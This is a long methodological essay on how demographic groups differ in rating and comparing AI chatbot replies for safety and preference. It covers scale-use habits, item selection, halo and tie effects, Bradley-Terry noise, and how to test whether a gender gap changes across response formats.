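The item effect is the rating a particular response tends to get from everyone who rated it. Including it bases the group effect on comparisons between people who rated the same responses. The rater effect accounts for some people being stricter than others in their group. The item effect doesn't work for PRISM because each participant rated only their own conversations, as Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. With one rater per item, the item effect can't be separated from error. Analysts can still include effects for the language model that wrote the reply and for the type of conversation. These correct for one group happening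 to get more replies from a weak model, but not for its members asking harder questions.

Participants also judged only the opening reply that they had scored highest. Suppose everyone sees the same four replies and would rate their safety at 60, 70, 80 and 95. Group A picks the safest reply and rates it 95. Group B picks the most useful reply, and usefulness here is unrelated to safety, so its safety ratings average 76. The groups agree about every reply, so the 19-point gap comes entirely from which ones they picked. Including a model effect in the analysis doesn't remove the gap, because participants choose among the particular replies in each conversation. Researchers have to prevent it when they collect the data, by asking participants to judge every reply or one chosen at random.

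A third problem is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression can raise the ratings of every attribute. PRISM participants judged the attributes after the conversation, so someone pleased with it may rate the reply as factual without checking it, and as safe without thinking about safety. If one group enjoyed its conversations more, it could rate all seven attributes higher.

Within-person centring removes a lift that is equal across attributes, but it has the same side effects here as it does for stated ratings. Holding the response's overall score constant instead could remove part of what analysts want to measure, because a response may have scored highly because it was safe. A better design has different people rate different attributes of the same response, so that one person's enthusiasm for one attribute can't affect the ratings of the others.

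Finally, participants could mark an attribute as not applicable, and some groups may do this more readily than others. Suppose women and men each have ten conversations, six about harmless subjects and four about risky ones, and both groups rate the replies in the risky ones 75 for safety. In the harmless ones, the women give 100, while the men mark safety as not applicable. The women's average is then 90 and the men's is 75, although both groups gave the same scores in the conversations where both rated safety.

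An analyst should therefore compare how often each group skipped the item before comparing the ratings. A fuller approach jointly models how likely a person is to answer, given their group and the subject, and what rating they give if they do. A cruder check fills in the missing ratings with high values, then with low ones, to see whether the gap between groups remains. Neither method is quite right when the conversation was about something like spreadsheets, because the person may not have formed any judgement about safety. It is then more sensible to compare the groups only on conversations where safety was at stake, as identified by people other than the raters.

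### When everyone rates the same content

Research on toxic comments had dealt with the first two of these problems before PRISM, because moderation datasets usually have several people rate each comment and the raters don't choose what to rate. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. All three pools rated the same online comments, many of which mentioned these groups. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on their ratings of identity-related comments.

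Goyal and colleagues read the comments on which the pools disagreed most and found nuanced differences, not just that one pool was stricter. They had expected that members of a group might recognise an insult that outsiders miss, but also accept a phrase that outsiders consider toxic. These differences in perception push ratings in opposite directions, so they can cancel out in a group's average. Recruitment probably made the pools more alike than the populations they came from, because a contractor tested candidates on what counts as toxic and selected the most accurate, although the test left out ambiguous examples about the two identities.

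In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) looked at more characteristics at once. For their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 participants each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"), which gave almost nine ratings per comment. Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points more offensive than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than people aged 18 to 25. Ratings did not differ significantly between women and men (a gap of 0.02 points) or by level of education.

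The reported p-values are too small for these gaps. The regression that Pei and Jurgens describe includes an effect for each comment but none for each rater, so it treats one person's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 people. In similar datasets that Saakyan and colleagues modelled, stable differences between raters make up a quarter or more of the variation that remains after accounting for items. If the same holds in POPQUORN, the true margins of error are, by a rough calculation, more than three times the reported ones, and many of the gaps would no longer be significant.

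Having everyone rate the same content doesn't remove differences in how people use the scale either. In a separate task with different participants, Black raters also judged the same emails more polite than other groups did. Black raters may really perceive more offence in Reddit comments and more courtesy in emails, but a tendency to choose higher numbers would produce both results, and some studies have found stronger agreement bias among African Americans.

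### How ratings rise with severity

When everyone rates the same items, differences in item quality can't explain why groups' ratings differ, but differences in perception and in scoring standards still can. A group that rates images half a point more harmful may see more harm in them, or it may reserve the lowest score for images that are entirely innocent. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) therefore use a five-step method to examine how a group's scores change as content becomes more severe.

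1. **Set a reference.** Each item counts as either safe or unsafe. The verdict can come from trained raters who follow written guidelines, or from the other ordinary raters. In the second case the researchers leave out the group under study, so that they don't compare it with itself. They also repeat the analysis with the line between safe and unsafe at each point of the scale, and average the results.
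2. **Find the share of unsafe items at each score.** Of all the items that the group scored 3, for example, what proportion does the reference count as unsafe? If the group's scores follow severity, this share rises from each score to the next.
3. **Add up the rises.** The share at each score is compared with the highest share reached up to each lower score. Rises add to the total and falls reduce it. Dividing by the largest possible total (6 on a scale from 0 to 4) gives the *monotonic precision area*, which runs from 0 to 1.
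4. **Measure how well the group separates safe from unsafe.** For each score, the researchers multiply the share of unsafe items that got exactly that score by the share of safe items that got a lower one. The sum over all scores is the *weighted recall area*. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one.
5. **Combine the two.** The researchers take the harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low.

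A hypothetical example shows what this leaves out. A lenient group and a strict group rate the same 100 images, half of them unsafe. Both groups rank the images in the same order, but the strict group scores each one two points higher.

| Lenient group's score | Strict group's score | Safe images | Unsafe images | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
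| 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 90% |

Both groups have a weighted recall area of 0.81 and a monotonic precision area of 0.27, although their average scores are two points apart. The measures therefore ignore a uniform difference in strictness and reflect how well each group tells severe from mild. They don't estimate a group's threshold, so an analyst would have to get that from the scores, for instance by finding the score at which half of the images are unsafe (1 for the lenient group and 3 for the strict one).

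The monotonic precision area still depends on how much of the scale a group uses. Both groups order the images sensibly but score only 0.27, because they use three of the five points, which limits their score to 0.33. A group that used all five points, with shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, would score 0.83. Mishra and colleagues intend this, since they want ratings that convey fine gradations. But a low value can come from either a habit of avoiding part of the scale or a different view of harm.

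They applied the method to DIVE, a dataset in which people from 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender rated how harmful AI-generated images were. Measured against the trained raters' verdicts, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. Among East Asian raters, the chance that an image violated the guidelines did not consistently rise as scores went from 1 to 3. It would therefore be wrong to train a reward model on these scores as if every extra point meant greater severity under the guidelines.

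With the other ordinary raters as the reference, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. The two analyses used the same scores from Black raters and differed only in the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole overlooks. A low value therefore indicates departure from the chosen reference rather than poor judgement, and the researchers warn against using the measures to exclude anyone. In a dataset of 107,620 online comments, they similarly found that groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision areas when other raters supplied the reference.

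### Culture and gender across eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues analysed PRISM together with datasets of shared items. They searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from, and only eight qualified. They then assigned raters to cultural zones, which group countries by shared history and by their people's answers to the World Values Survey. Their models included a rater effect and, where possible, an item effect.

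In six of the eight datasets, adding raters' cultural zone to models that already accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the prediction of safety ratings. But on average it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by less than 5%, so most of the variation between individuals has little to do with their demographics or zone.

Groups of raters can disagree sharply about particular items even when the average gap between them is small. The researchers divided raters into four quadrants by whether their country leans traditional or secular, and whether it prioritises survival or self-expression. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered a comment criticising the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The researchers call an item culturally sensitive if the probability that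 a majority in only one quadrant would consider it unsafe exceeds a threshold. About 10% of items qualified at a threshold of 50%, and about 3% at 70%.

Some of these will be due to chance, because a quadrant needed only three raters to be counted. Also, most of the graded scales counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe, so a quadrant whose raters seldom used the lowest point would flag more items regardless of what they thought of the items.

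Saakyan and colleagues measured harm in PRISM by subtracting each safety judgement from 100, so a lower score means the participant judged the reply safer. Their models cover 7,014 judgements by 1,279 people, include effects for the rater, the language model and its provider, and adjust for conversation type and familiarity with language models. With age and ethnicity held constant, women judged the replies they had picked slightly safer than men did, with harm scores 3.2 points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 4.7), or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Adding the cultural zone left the difference almost unchanged, at 3.3 points.

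The same analysis reports a larger gender gap of −4.16 (−5.86 to −2.47), but this figure applies only to participants whose country of birth scores zero on a scale from traditional to secular values. It comes from a model in which the gap varies with that score, shrinking by 2.6 points for each step towards secular values. Together, the added interactions did not significantly improve the model, so the simpler estimate of about three points is safer to use.

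In several datasets of shared items, women instead rated content as *more* harmful than men did:

| Dataset | What people rated | Average raters per item | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A reply they had picked themselves | 1 | 3.2 points less harmful (0–100) |
| CREHate | Online posts | 26 | Odds of "harmful" 27% higher |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 32 | About 0.25 points more harmful (0–4) |
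| Severity | 66 kinds of harmful content | 742 | 0.12 points more harmful (0–4) |
| D3 | Potentially offensive text | 30 | 0.26 points more offensive in English-speaking countries, about 0.28 points less in Confucian ones |
| POPQUORN | Reddit comments | 9 | No significant difference |

Several confounds could explain the reversal. Women may have asked about less risky subjects. In the PRISM models, judgements were 6.1 points less favourable in controversial conversations than in free ones, almost twice the gender gap, so a modest difference between women's and men's subjects within each conversation type could account for the whole gap. Women may also have picked safer replies, or been more pleased with their conversations in general. The content differs as well. Abusive posts and violent images raise issues that a 50-word chatbot reply seldom does, and women could be more sensitive to those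 issues without being stricter about chatbots. D3 also shows that the gender gap can change direction between cultures even when the items are the same.

Cultural gaps in PRISM need the same caution. Participants born in the Confucian zone, which includes China and Japan, rated replies 7.2 points less safe than participants born in English-speaking countries did. Harzing's finding that Chinese and Japanese respondents often choose the middle of a scale could explain part of this gap, because safety ratings average 85 and choosing the middle lowers them. Harzing's findings would not explain why participants born in Latin America rated replies 4.6 points less safe, because people in most of Latin America agreed more readily than northern Europeans, which would raise their ratings.

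A mixed panel could narrow down the explanations for PRISM's gender gap by rating a sample of the replies that women and men picked, without knowing who picked them. If the panel also rated the replies women picked three points safer, the gap would come from what women and men asked and chose. If it found no difference, the gap would come from how women and men rated the replies they picked, and researchers would still have to separate perception from standards, scale use and the halo effect.

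## Forced choices: what they remove and what they hide

When people choose between two replies instead of rating them, differences in how they use a rating scale can't explain differences in their answers. Suppose a generous rater gives two replies 90 and 80 for safety, and a severe rater gives them 60 and 50. Their ratings are 30 points apart, but both rate the first reply higher and would pick it in a forced choice.

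The equation for stated ratings shows why. If θ_A and θ_B now stand for what a person thinks of replies A and B, the person prefers A when a + b × θ_A is greater than a + b × θ_B. The intercept a is on both sides, so it cancels. Any positive slope b leaves the order unchanged, so a tendency to use the ends of the scale makes no difference either.

### Fifteen experts who both rated and compared

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, the same specialists compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

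The five experts used the scale very differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, although everyone could consult reference paintings that illustrated each score. All five agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% of the same pairs when the researchers derived the comparisons from their scores.

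Not all of this improvement comes from removing habits. An expert who has only five scores for 50 paintings must give many of them the same score, and a direct comparison can separate them. The experts had also seen every painting before they began comparing, and they spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage with equal numbers of judgements.

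The comparisons revealed a new difference between experts in how often they called a tie, since some never did and one did so in 25.7% of cases. These findings concern individual experts' judgments of the beauty of images. They show how much people can differ in their use of a scale, but not that its use differs by gender or age.

### Weak preferences and noisy answers

People don't always make the same choice, so models of choice use probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, which links a reward model's scores to preferences, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their values, v_A − v_B. The analyst therefore has to decide where zero lies. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the values of all items sum to zero.

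The model's formula follows from a simple account of choosing. Each time someone considers a reply, its value to them varies a little around its usual level, and they pick whichever reply seems better at that moment. If these variations follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. In its usual form, the size of the variations, or *noise*, is 1. If the noise is s instead, the formula becomes

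P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B) / s))

Suppose two groups both value A 2 points more than B. The first has s = 1 and chooses A 88% of the time. The second has twice the noise (s = 2), perhaps because its members are answering in a second language or on a small screen, and chooses A only 73% of the time. A third group with s = 1 that values A just 1 point more than B would also choose it 73% of the time. As Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) state in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, choices between two options reveal only the difference in value divided by the noise, so doubling both leaves every percentage the same.

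The standard model assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes explicit. A developer who relies on the model will conclude that a group with noisier choices has weaker preferences.

The same work also derives the formula by fixing each person's choice and letting the randomness come from drawing different people. In that case, 73% could mean that 73% of a group would always choose A and the other 27% would always choose B. So the figure may come from people who barely care which they get, people who care but answer erratically, or people who disagree with each other. A developer who gave the whole group A would do little harm in the first two cases but would let down about a quarter of the group in the third. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't recover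 how preferences are distributed among annotators who differ, and that recovering the distribution requires rankings of at least three responses. Giving the same people the same pair twice would also help to distinguish erratic answers from disagreement.

Asking about several kinds of pairs gives another clue. Suppose group A has a difference of 2 on pairs that differ in safety, 3 on pairs that differ in factuality and 1 on pairs that differ in tone. The table gives the share of choices for the better reply in each kind of pair.

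| Pair differs in | Group A | Group B, same values but twice the noise | Group B, cares half as much about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Factuality | 95% | 82% | 95% |
| Tone | 73% | 62% | 73% |

Only the pairs that don't involve safety can distinguish the two versions of group B. Extra noise pulls every percentage towards 50%, while a weaker interest in safety affects only the safety pairs. Even those other pairs wouldn't distinguish a noisy group from one that cares half as much about everything.

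Analysts can build such differences into the model. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, gave each annotator a separate offset and slope. It bounded both so that the model couldn't use extreme slopes to account for contradictory answers. Unlike the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, this one always ranked the question author's preferred answer among the top three of five options.

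Khorasani and colleagues proved that knowing how much better one response is than another can separate the noise on a prompt from the differences in value, but only under certain conditions and never from a single pair of responses. Most prompts in their training data had only one pair. Asking people to rate the margin on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" also doesn't give known margins, because such a scale reintroduces response styles.

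### Position, length and inattention

A forced choice cancels a habit only if the habit affects both options equally, and some habits favour one of them. The simplest is a preference for whichever reply comes first or last. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators preferred the second response more often, by 5.1 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that either stronger models wrote more of the second responses or the response people read last made more of an impression. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options swapped, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Position therefore seems to have a small effect on people on average, but an average can hide a group that is more susceptible.

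Researchers usually randomise the order of the replies, which prevents position from favouring one model but doesn't remove its effect entirely. Suppose a group values A 2 points more than B and adds 1 point to whichever reply comes first. It chooses A 95% of the time when A is first and 73% when A is second, which averages 84%. A group with the same preference but no such habit would choose A 88% of the time, so the groups would differ by 4 percentage points even though they agree about the replies.

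Randomising the order of replies doesn't remove the effect of length. If safer replies tend to be longer, say because they include warnings, a group that likes long replies will choose the safer ones more often even if it doesn't care about safety. Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing replies of similar length, or by estimating the effect of length and adjusting for it. But they should first ask whether the preference for length is a bias. Choosing a longer reply because it gives more detail is an ordinary preference. Length misleads only when people take it as a sign of some other quality, such as accuracy, that the reply doesn't have.

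Inattention pulls choices towards 50%, as noise does. If a fifth of a group picks at random and the rest choose A 88% of the time, the whole group chooses A about 80% of the time. A fifth is plausible for an online survey. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, excluded 647 of 2,999 participants from their main study for failing at least one of three attention checks. If one group fails such checks more often, the members who remain after exclusions may no longer be typical of that group.

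### The same order with different intensity

A forced choice records which reply a person prefers but not how strongly, so it removes the effect of generous rating habits but also hides how much people care. Suppose group A rates two replies 90 and 40, and group B rates them 90 and 80. If there is no noise, everyone in both groups chooses the first reply, and the 40-point gap between the groups' ratings of the second reply disappears. Group B may be reluctant to give low scores, in which case the gap came from how people used the scale. Or group B may mind the second reply less, in which case the gap was real and the choices couldn't show it. Identical choices therefore don't prove that a gap in ratings came from the scale.

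Noise makes the percentages somewhat informative about intensity, because people waver less when the difference between replies is large. But the percentages also depend on the amount of noise, and they reveal little about intensity when one reply is much better. Differences of 5 and 8 both produce choices of A more than 99% of the time, so two groups with quite different strengths of feeling would look the same.

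The strength of a preference shows more clearly when choosing one good thing means giving up another. Suppose reply X is safer than reply Y, and the extra safety is worth 3 points to group A and 1.5 to group B. If Y is more helpful by an amount worth 1 point to everyone, both groups choose X. If the extra helpfulness is worth 2 points, all of group A chooses X and all of group B chooses Y. If it is worth 4, both groups choose Y. Neither group's preferences change, but the gap in their choices goes from zero to 100 percentage points and back to zero. A study that finds no gap may have used pairs in which both groups clearly preferred the same reply.

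*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) instead measures intensity by how much people would pay for the response they prefer. It argues that annotators often don't know how to put a number on a response's quality. Money gives everyone a common unit, but people with higher incomes can offer more for the same improvement, which is a drawback when comparing demographic groups.

Choices can also reveal differences that ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators' choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' earlier helpfulness ratings. But when both responses had the same rating on the five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A difference between demographic groups could likewise appear in choices but not in coarse ratings.

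### What a tie option changes

Many studies let people call a tie, so their comparisons are not forced choices in the strict sense. The Bradley-Terry model then needs a third outcome. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use an extension by the statistician Roger Davidson. If d is the difference v_A − v_B and ν (nu) is the readiness to call a tie, then

P(A) = e^(d/2) / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B) = e^(−d/2) / Z

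where Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With ν = 0 this is the original model. The table keeps the difference at 2 and changes only the readiness to call a tie.

| ν | A | Tie | B | A's share, leaving out ties | A's share, counting a tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 38% | 56% | 5% | 88% | 67% |

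The preference is the same in every row. But if an analyst counts ties as half a win for each side, as leaderboards often do, a group that reports more ties will seem to have a weaker preference. Leaving out the ties fixes this in the model, but in practice it also discards people's view that the replies were equally good, and it can leave few comparisons to analyse.

Removing the tie option makes people who would have used it pick a winner. In *PARIKSHA*, when both responses contained invented content, people picked a winner in 53% of cases. If the researchers had required a choice, nearly half of the preferences between such responses would have come from people who didn't want to choose.

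### Age and country in choices between chatbots

HUMAINE, a dataset by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, is the largest source discussed here on group differences in such comparisons, with 23,404 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. All three work for Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's participants. Each participant wrote messages on a subject of their choice, and two anonymous models, out of 28, replied side by side. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or called a tie, first on each of four qualities and then overall.

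The researchers ranked the models for each demographic group and measured the average difference between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank. The difference was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. A habit of rating every model high or low could not have produced these differences, because participants gave no ratings.

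Some of the movement in ranks is due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a few votes could reorder them. But the 22 groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons (between 1,848 and 2,636 each), so chance should move ranks about as much for ethnicity as for age, and is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much. Differences in conversation topics might explain it. If older people asked more about their health and younger people more about technology, they could rank the models differently because the models were good at different things, even if everyone wanted the same from an answer. HUMAINE did not recruit or analyse participants by gender, so it provides no evidence about differences between women and men.

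The share of ties in the overall verdict also rose with age, from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. Petrova and colleagues interpret this as indecisiveness and suggest that older people notice less of the qualities that set models apart for younger people. Older people may also just call ties more readily. The groups also didn't compare the same pairs equally often, because an algorithm chose pairs separately for each group and favoured those whose outcome was hardest to predict. For each question, the statistical model uses the same value of ν for every age group. If older people do call ties more readily, it can fit their extra ties only by placing the models being compared closer together for them, which would understate their preferences.

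For trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall verdict. People had little reason to call one model safer than the other in ordinary conversations about cooking or sport. Two groups that care about safety to very different degrees would both mostly choose ties here, so similar answers would be very weak evidence that they care about it equally. The researchers recommend dedicated scenarios for these qualities, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

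Small samples are a greater problem in *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025). The paper reanalysed more than 1,300 comparisons between nine models' responses to personal dilemmas, such as whether someone short of money should lend some to a relative. The rank of one model, Qwen1.5-110B, differed by up to seven places between British and American participants.

There were 181 British participants but only 26 Americans. At about six comparisons each, the Americans would have made roughly 160 comparisons, or about 20 for each model that the researchers ranked against their reference model. A win rate based on 20 comparisons has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 percentage points, which is enough to move a model most of the way up or down a list of nine. The comparison between 113 women and 93 men is more reliable, but it also spreads a modest number of choices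 across many models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that empathy explains some of these differences. Participants with high scores on an empathy questionnaire put Llama-3-70B in their top two, although it ranked fifth overall, and those with low scores put Qwen1.5-110B first or second. The researchers say that women and British participants, as the more empathetic groups, tended to share the high scorers' preferences. The women did score higher than the men, but the paper's own figures give the Americans higher scores than the British on both kinds of empathy it measured (3.11 against 2.89, and 3.18 against 2.94). The empathy scores also come from an agreement scale, so this explanation of the participants' choices relies on the kind of rating that forced choices are supposed to avoid.

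### Whether people should have to choose

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors accidents in which a self-driving car could save only one of two groups, and asked which it should save. Its creators concluded from millions of answers that people favour saving the young over the old and women over men, among other preferences. Bigman and Gray suspected that the question had produced some of these preferences. They randomly assigned British and American participants to one of two versions of a simpler survey. In one, participants had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the opposite. The other added the option of treating both groups equally.

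Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equality chose it. These results are compatible because a person who thinks a car should ignore gender must still pick someone when equality isn't an option, and a slight leaning is enough to decide the choice. The 87.7% measures how many people lean towards saving women, but not how strongly. In the Moral Machine, where the two groups could differ in age, number and several other respects at once, the preference for saving women was weak.

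Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, objected in a published reply that the new option was worded more attractively than the other two. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have described a car that kills men and women indiscriminately. Awad and colleagues also pointed out that when Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The second study also recruited from a different online panel, so wording may not be the only cause. On gender, support for equality fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%.

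The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had adjusted a set of sliders after making their choices. Each slider ran from one preference to its opposite, with equality in the middle. Equality was the most common answer for gender, as in the survey, but not for age, where users clearly favoured the young. In the survey, about 80% of participants had wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. The results for age differed even though both formats let people choose equality, so adding a neutral option doesn't by itself reveal what people really want.

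These studies compared preferences about victims, but forced choices can exaggerate a gap between groups of respondents in the same way. Suppose 90% of women and 75% of men pick the safer of two almost identical replies when they have to choose. If they could call a tie, 95% of each group might do so, and the gap could then be at most 5 points. A developer whose system must give one of the two replies can use the forced choices to decide which. But the 15-point gap would be a poor reason to train separate models for women and men, because nearly everyone in both groups would be content with either reply.

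## How to test whether a group gap survives a change of format

To test whether a gap between women's and men's ratings also appears when people choose between responses, a researcher has to compare two gaps, each with its own margin of error, and make sure that only the format differs.

### Fixing the question in advance

A researcher should write down the attribute, the groups, the formats and the smallest change in the gap that would matter before seeing any answers. Otherwise, she can try seven attributes and several age boundaries, then report whichever gap changes. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, cites a demonstration that such freedom can raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to more than 30%. If she chooses the boundary between "younger" and "older" because it gives the largest gap, then tests that gap on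 the same data, her analysis is circular, a mistake described by Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*.

Chen and colleagues wrote a time-stamped plan before they fitted their main models, and labelled the analyses they added later as exploratory. They did not register the plan publicly, so readers cannot verify its date.

### The same people and the same subject

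The researcher can ask everyone in both formats, or randomly assign half of the women and half of the men to each. When the same people answer in both formats, some will try to be consistent, as respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey may have done when they rated proposals just after choosing between them. Random assignment avoids this problem because each person answers in only one format, but it requires far more people.

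A good compromise is to ask everyone in both formats and randomise which comes first. The first answers alone then form an experiment in which a random half of respondents gets each format. If the gap changes between formats in the first answers but not in the full data, respondents are probably hiding the effect of the format by trying to keep their second answers consistent with their first.

PRISM doesn't allow this check, because every participant gave the stated ratings first and scored replies afterwards. A difference between the two could come from the format or from the experience of talking to chatbots in between. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that answers can change between two measurements because time passes or people get used to the task. A researcher could measure that change by asking some participants to repeat the stated ratings after their conversations.

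The subject matter should also match across formats. Someone who rates the importance of safety in general and then chooses between answers about medicines has answered two different questions. The researcher could ask how important safety is in answers about medicines, then have everyone choose between the same pairs of answers. An independent panel should judge beforehand which answer in each pair is safer. Chen and colleagues propose a similar follow-up to their own study that would match content and timing across formats and vary concrete properties separately from the attributes.

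### Estimating each gap in a common unit

If 400 people each make 20 choices between two options, the researcher has 8,000 choices but only 400 independent observations. Makin and Orban de Xivry give an example in which ten people are each measured twice. With ten data points, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, but an analyst who wrongly treats all twenty measurements as independent needs only 0.44. The simplest remedy is to give each person one score per format, such as the number of safer answers they picked out of 20. A mixed model, which includes an effect for each person, can use all the answers without this error.

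The researcher should also adjust each gap for other differences between the groups. If the women in the sample are younger than the men, part of the gender gap may be an age gap. The adjustment should let the effect of age differ between formats, because age could affect choices more than ratings. Otherwise the gender gap could seem to change when only the age gap had. Some adjustments remove part of the gap being measured. If women use chatbots less and this makes them more cautious, adjusting for chatbot use hides a real difference, so it helps to report the gap with and without that adjustment.

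Dividing each gap by the standard deviation within groups gives a *standardised gap*. If women pick 12.6 safer answers on average and men pick 12, with a standard deviation of 3, the standardised gap is 0.2. A 5-point gap on PRISM's safety slider is about the same size when standardised.

Standardising can't fully undo a ceiling effect. A useful check is to compare every woman with every man and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the woman scores higher. This uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. With bell-shaped distributions, a standardised gap of 0.2 means the woman scores higher in about 56% of pairs. If a change of format alters the standardised gap but not this percentage, the spacing of the scale is a likelier cause than a change in preferences.

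### Correcting for unreliable answers

Random error also makes standardised gaps smaller. It averages out in the mean of a large group, so the difference between women's and men's means stays the same, but it spreads individual answers further apart. Dividing by this larger spread gives a smaller result. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people and not error, and the relationship is

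observed standardised gap = true standardised gap × √reliability

Suppose people's stable views have a standard deviation of 20 points and women's mean is 6 points higher, so the true gap is 0.30 standard deviations. In a format with a reliability of 0.8, measurement error raises the standard deviation to 22.4 points and the gap appears as 0.27. At a reliability of 0.3, the standard deviation is 36.5 points and the gap appears as 0.16. A researcher who used stated ratings for the first measurement and another format for the second could report that the gap had shrunk by 40%, although nobody's preferences had changed.

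To undo the bias from measurement noise, the researcher divides each observed gap and its margin of error by the square root of that format's reliability. With about 400 people per group, a gap of 0.16 ± 0.14 becomes 0.30 ± 0.26. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost precision.

An analyst can estimate reliability by asking people twice, or by splitting each person's answers into random halves and correlating the halves. When Chen and colleagues split PRISM participants' conversations this way, the halves correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 for choice reasons, but at only about 0.02 for estimates of how strongly each person's scores rose with features such as length. The full data are more reliable than either half, at roughly 0.7 to 0.86 for the choice reasons and 0.04 for the estimates. With reliability that low, a true gap of 0.30 in the estimates would appear as 0.06. PRISM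 asked for each stated rating only once, so the reliability of those ratings can't be calculated this way.

A single choice between two options is an unreliable measure of a person's preferences, but reliability rises with the number of pairs each person judges. If one pair has a reliability of 0.1, ten pairs have 0.53 and twenty have 0.69. A true gap of 0.30 would appear as 0.09 with one pair, 0.22 with ten and 0.25 with twenty.

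Dividing by the square root of the reliability corrects only for random error. A stable habit of agreeing with everything makes ratings more reliable, and the correction doesn't remove its effect on the gap. When people choose between two options, random error also pulls a group's average towards 50%, and the correction doesn't undo that either.

### Testing the change itself

Once both gaps are in the same unit, a single model can estimate how much they differ:

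score = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × choice + β₃ × (woman × choice) + controls + person effect + error

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "choice" is 1 for a score from choices and 0 for a stated rating. The gap in stated ratings is β₁ and the gap in choices is β₁ + β₃, so β₃ is the change in the gap. Statisticians call β₃ the *group-by-format interaction*, and the main test is whether it differs from zero.

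Finding that a gap is significant in one format but not in the other doesn't show that the gap changed, though many researchers conclude that it did. A blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, illustrates the mistake with two experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10, so only the first is significant. But the difference of 15 has a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

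Suppose 393 women and 393 men give stated ratings, and another 393 of each make choices. The gap between women and men is 0.20 in the ratings (p = 0.005) and 0.12 in the choices (p = 0.09). Only the gap in the ratings is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the estimated change between formats is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.28. The data are therefore compatible with a gap that vanished, stayed the same or grew.

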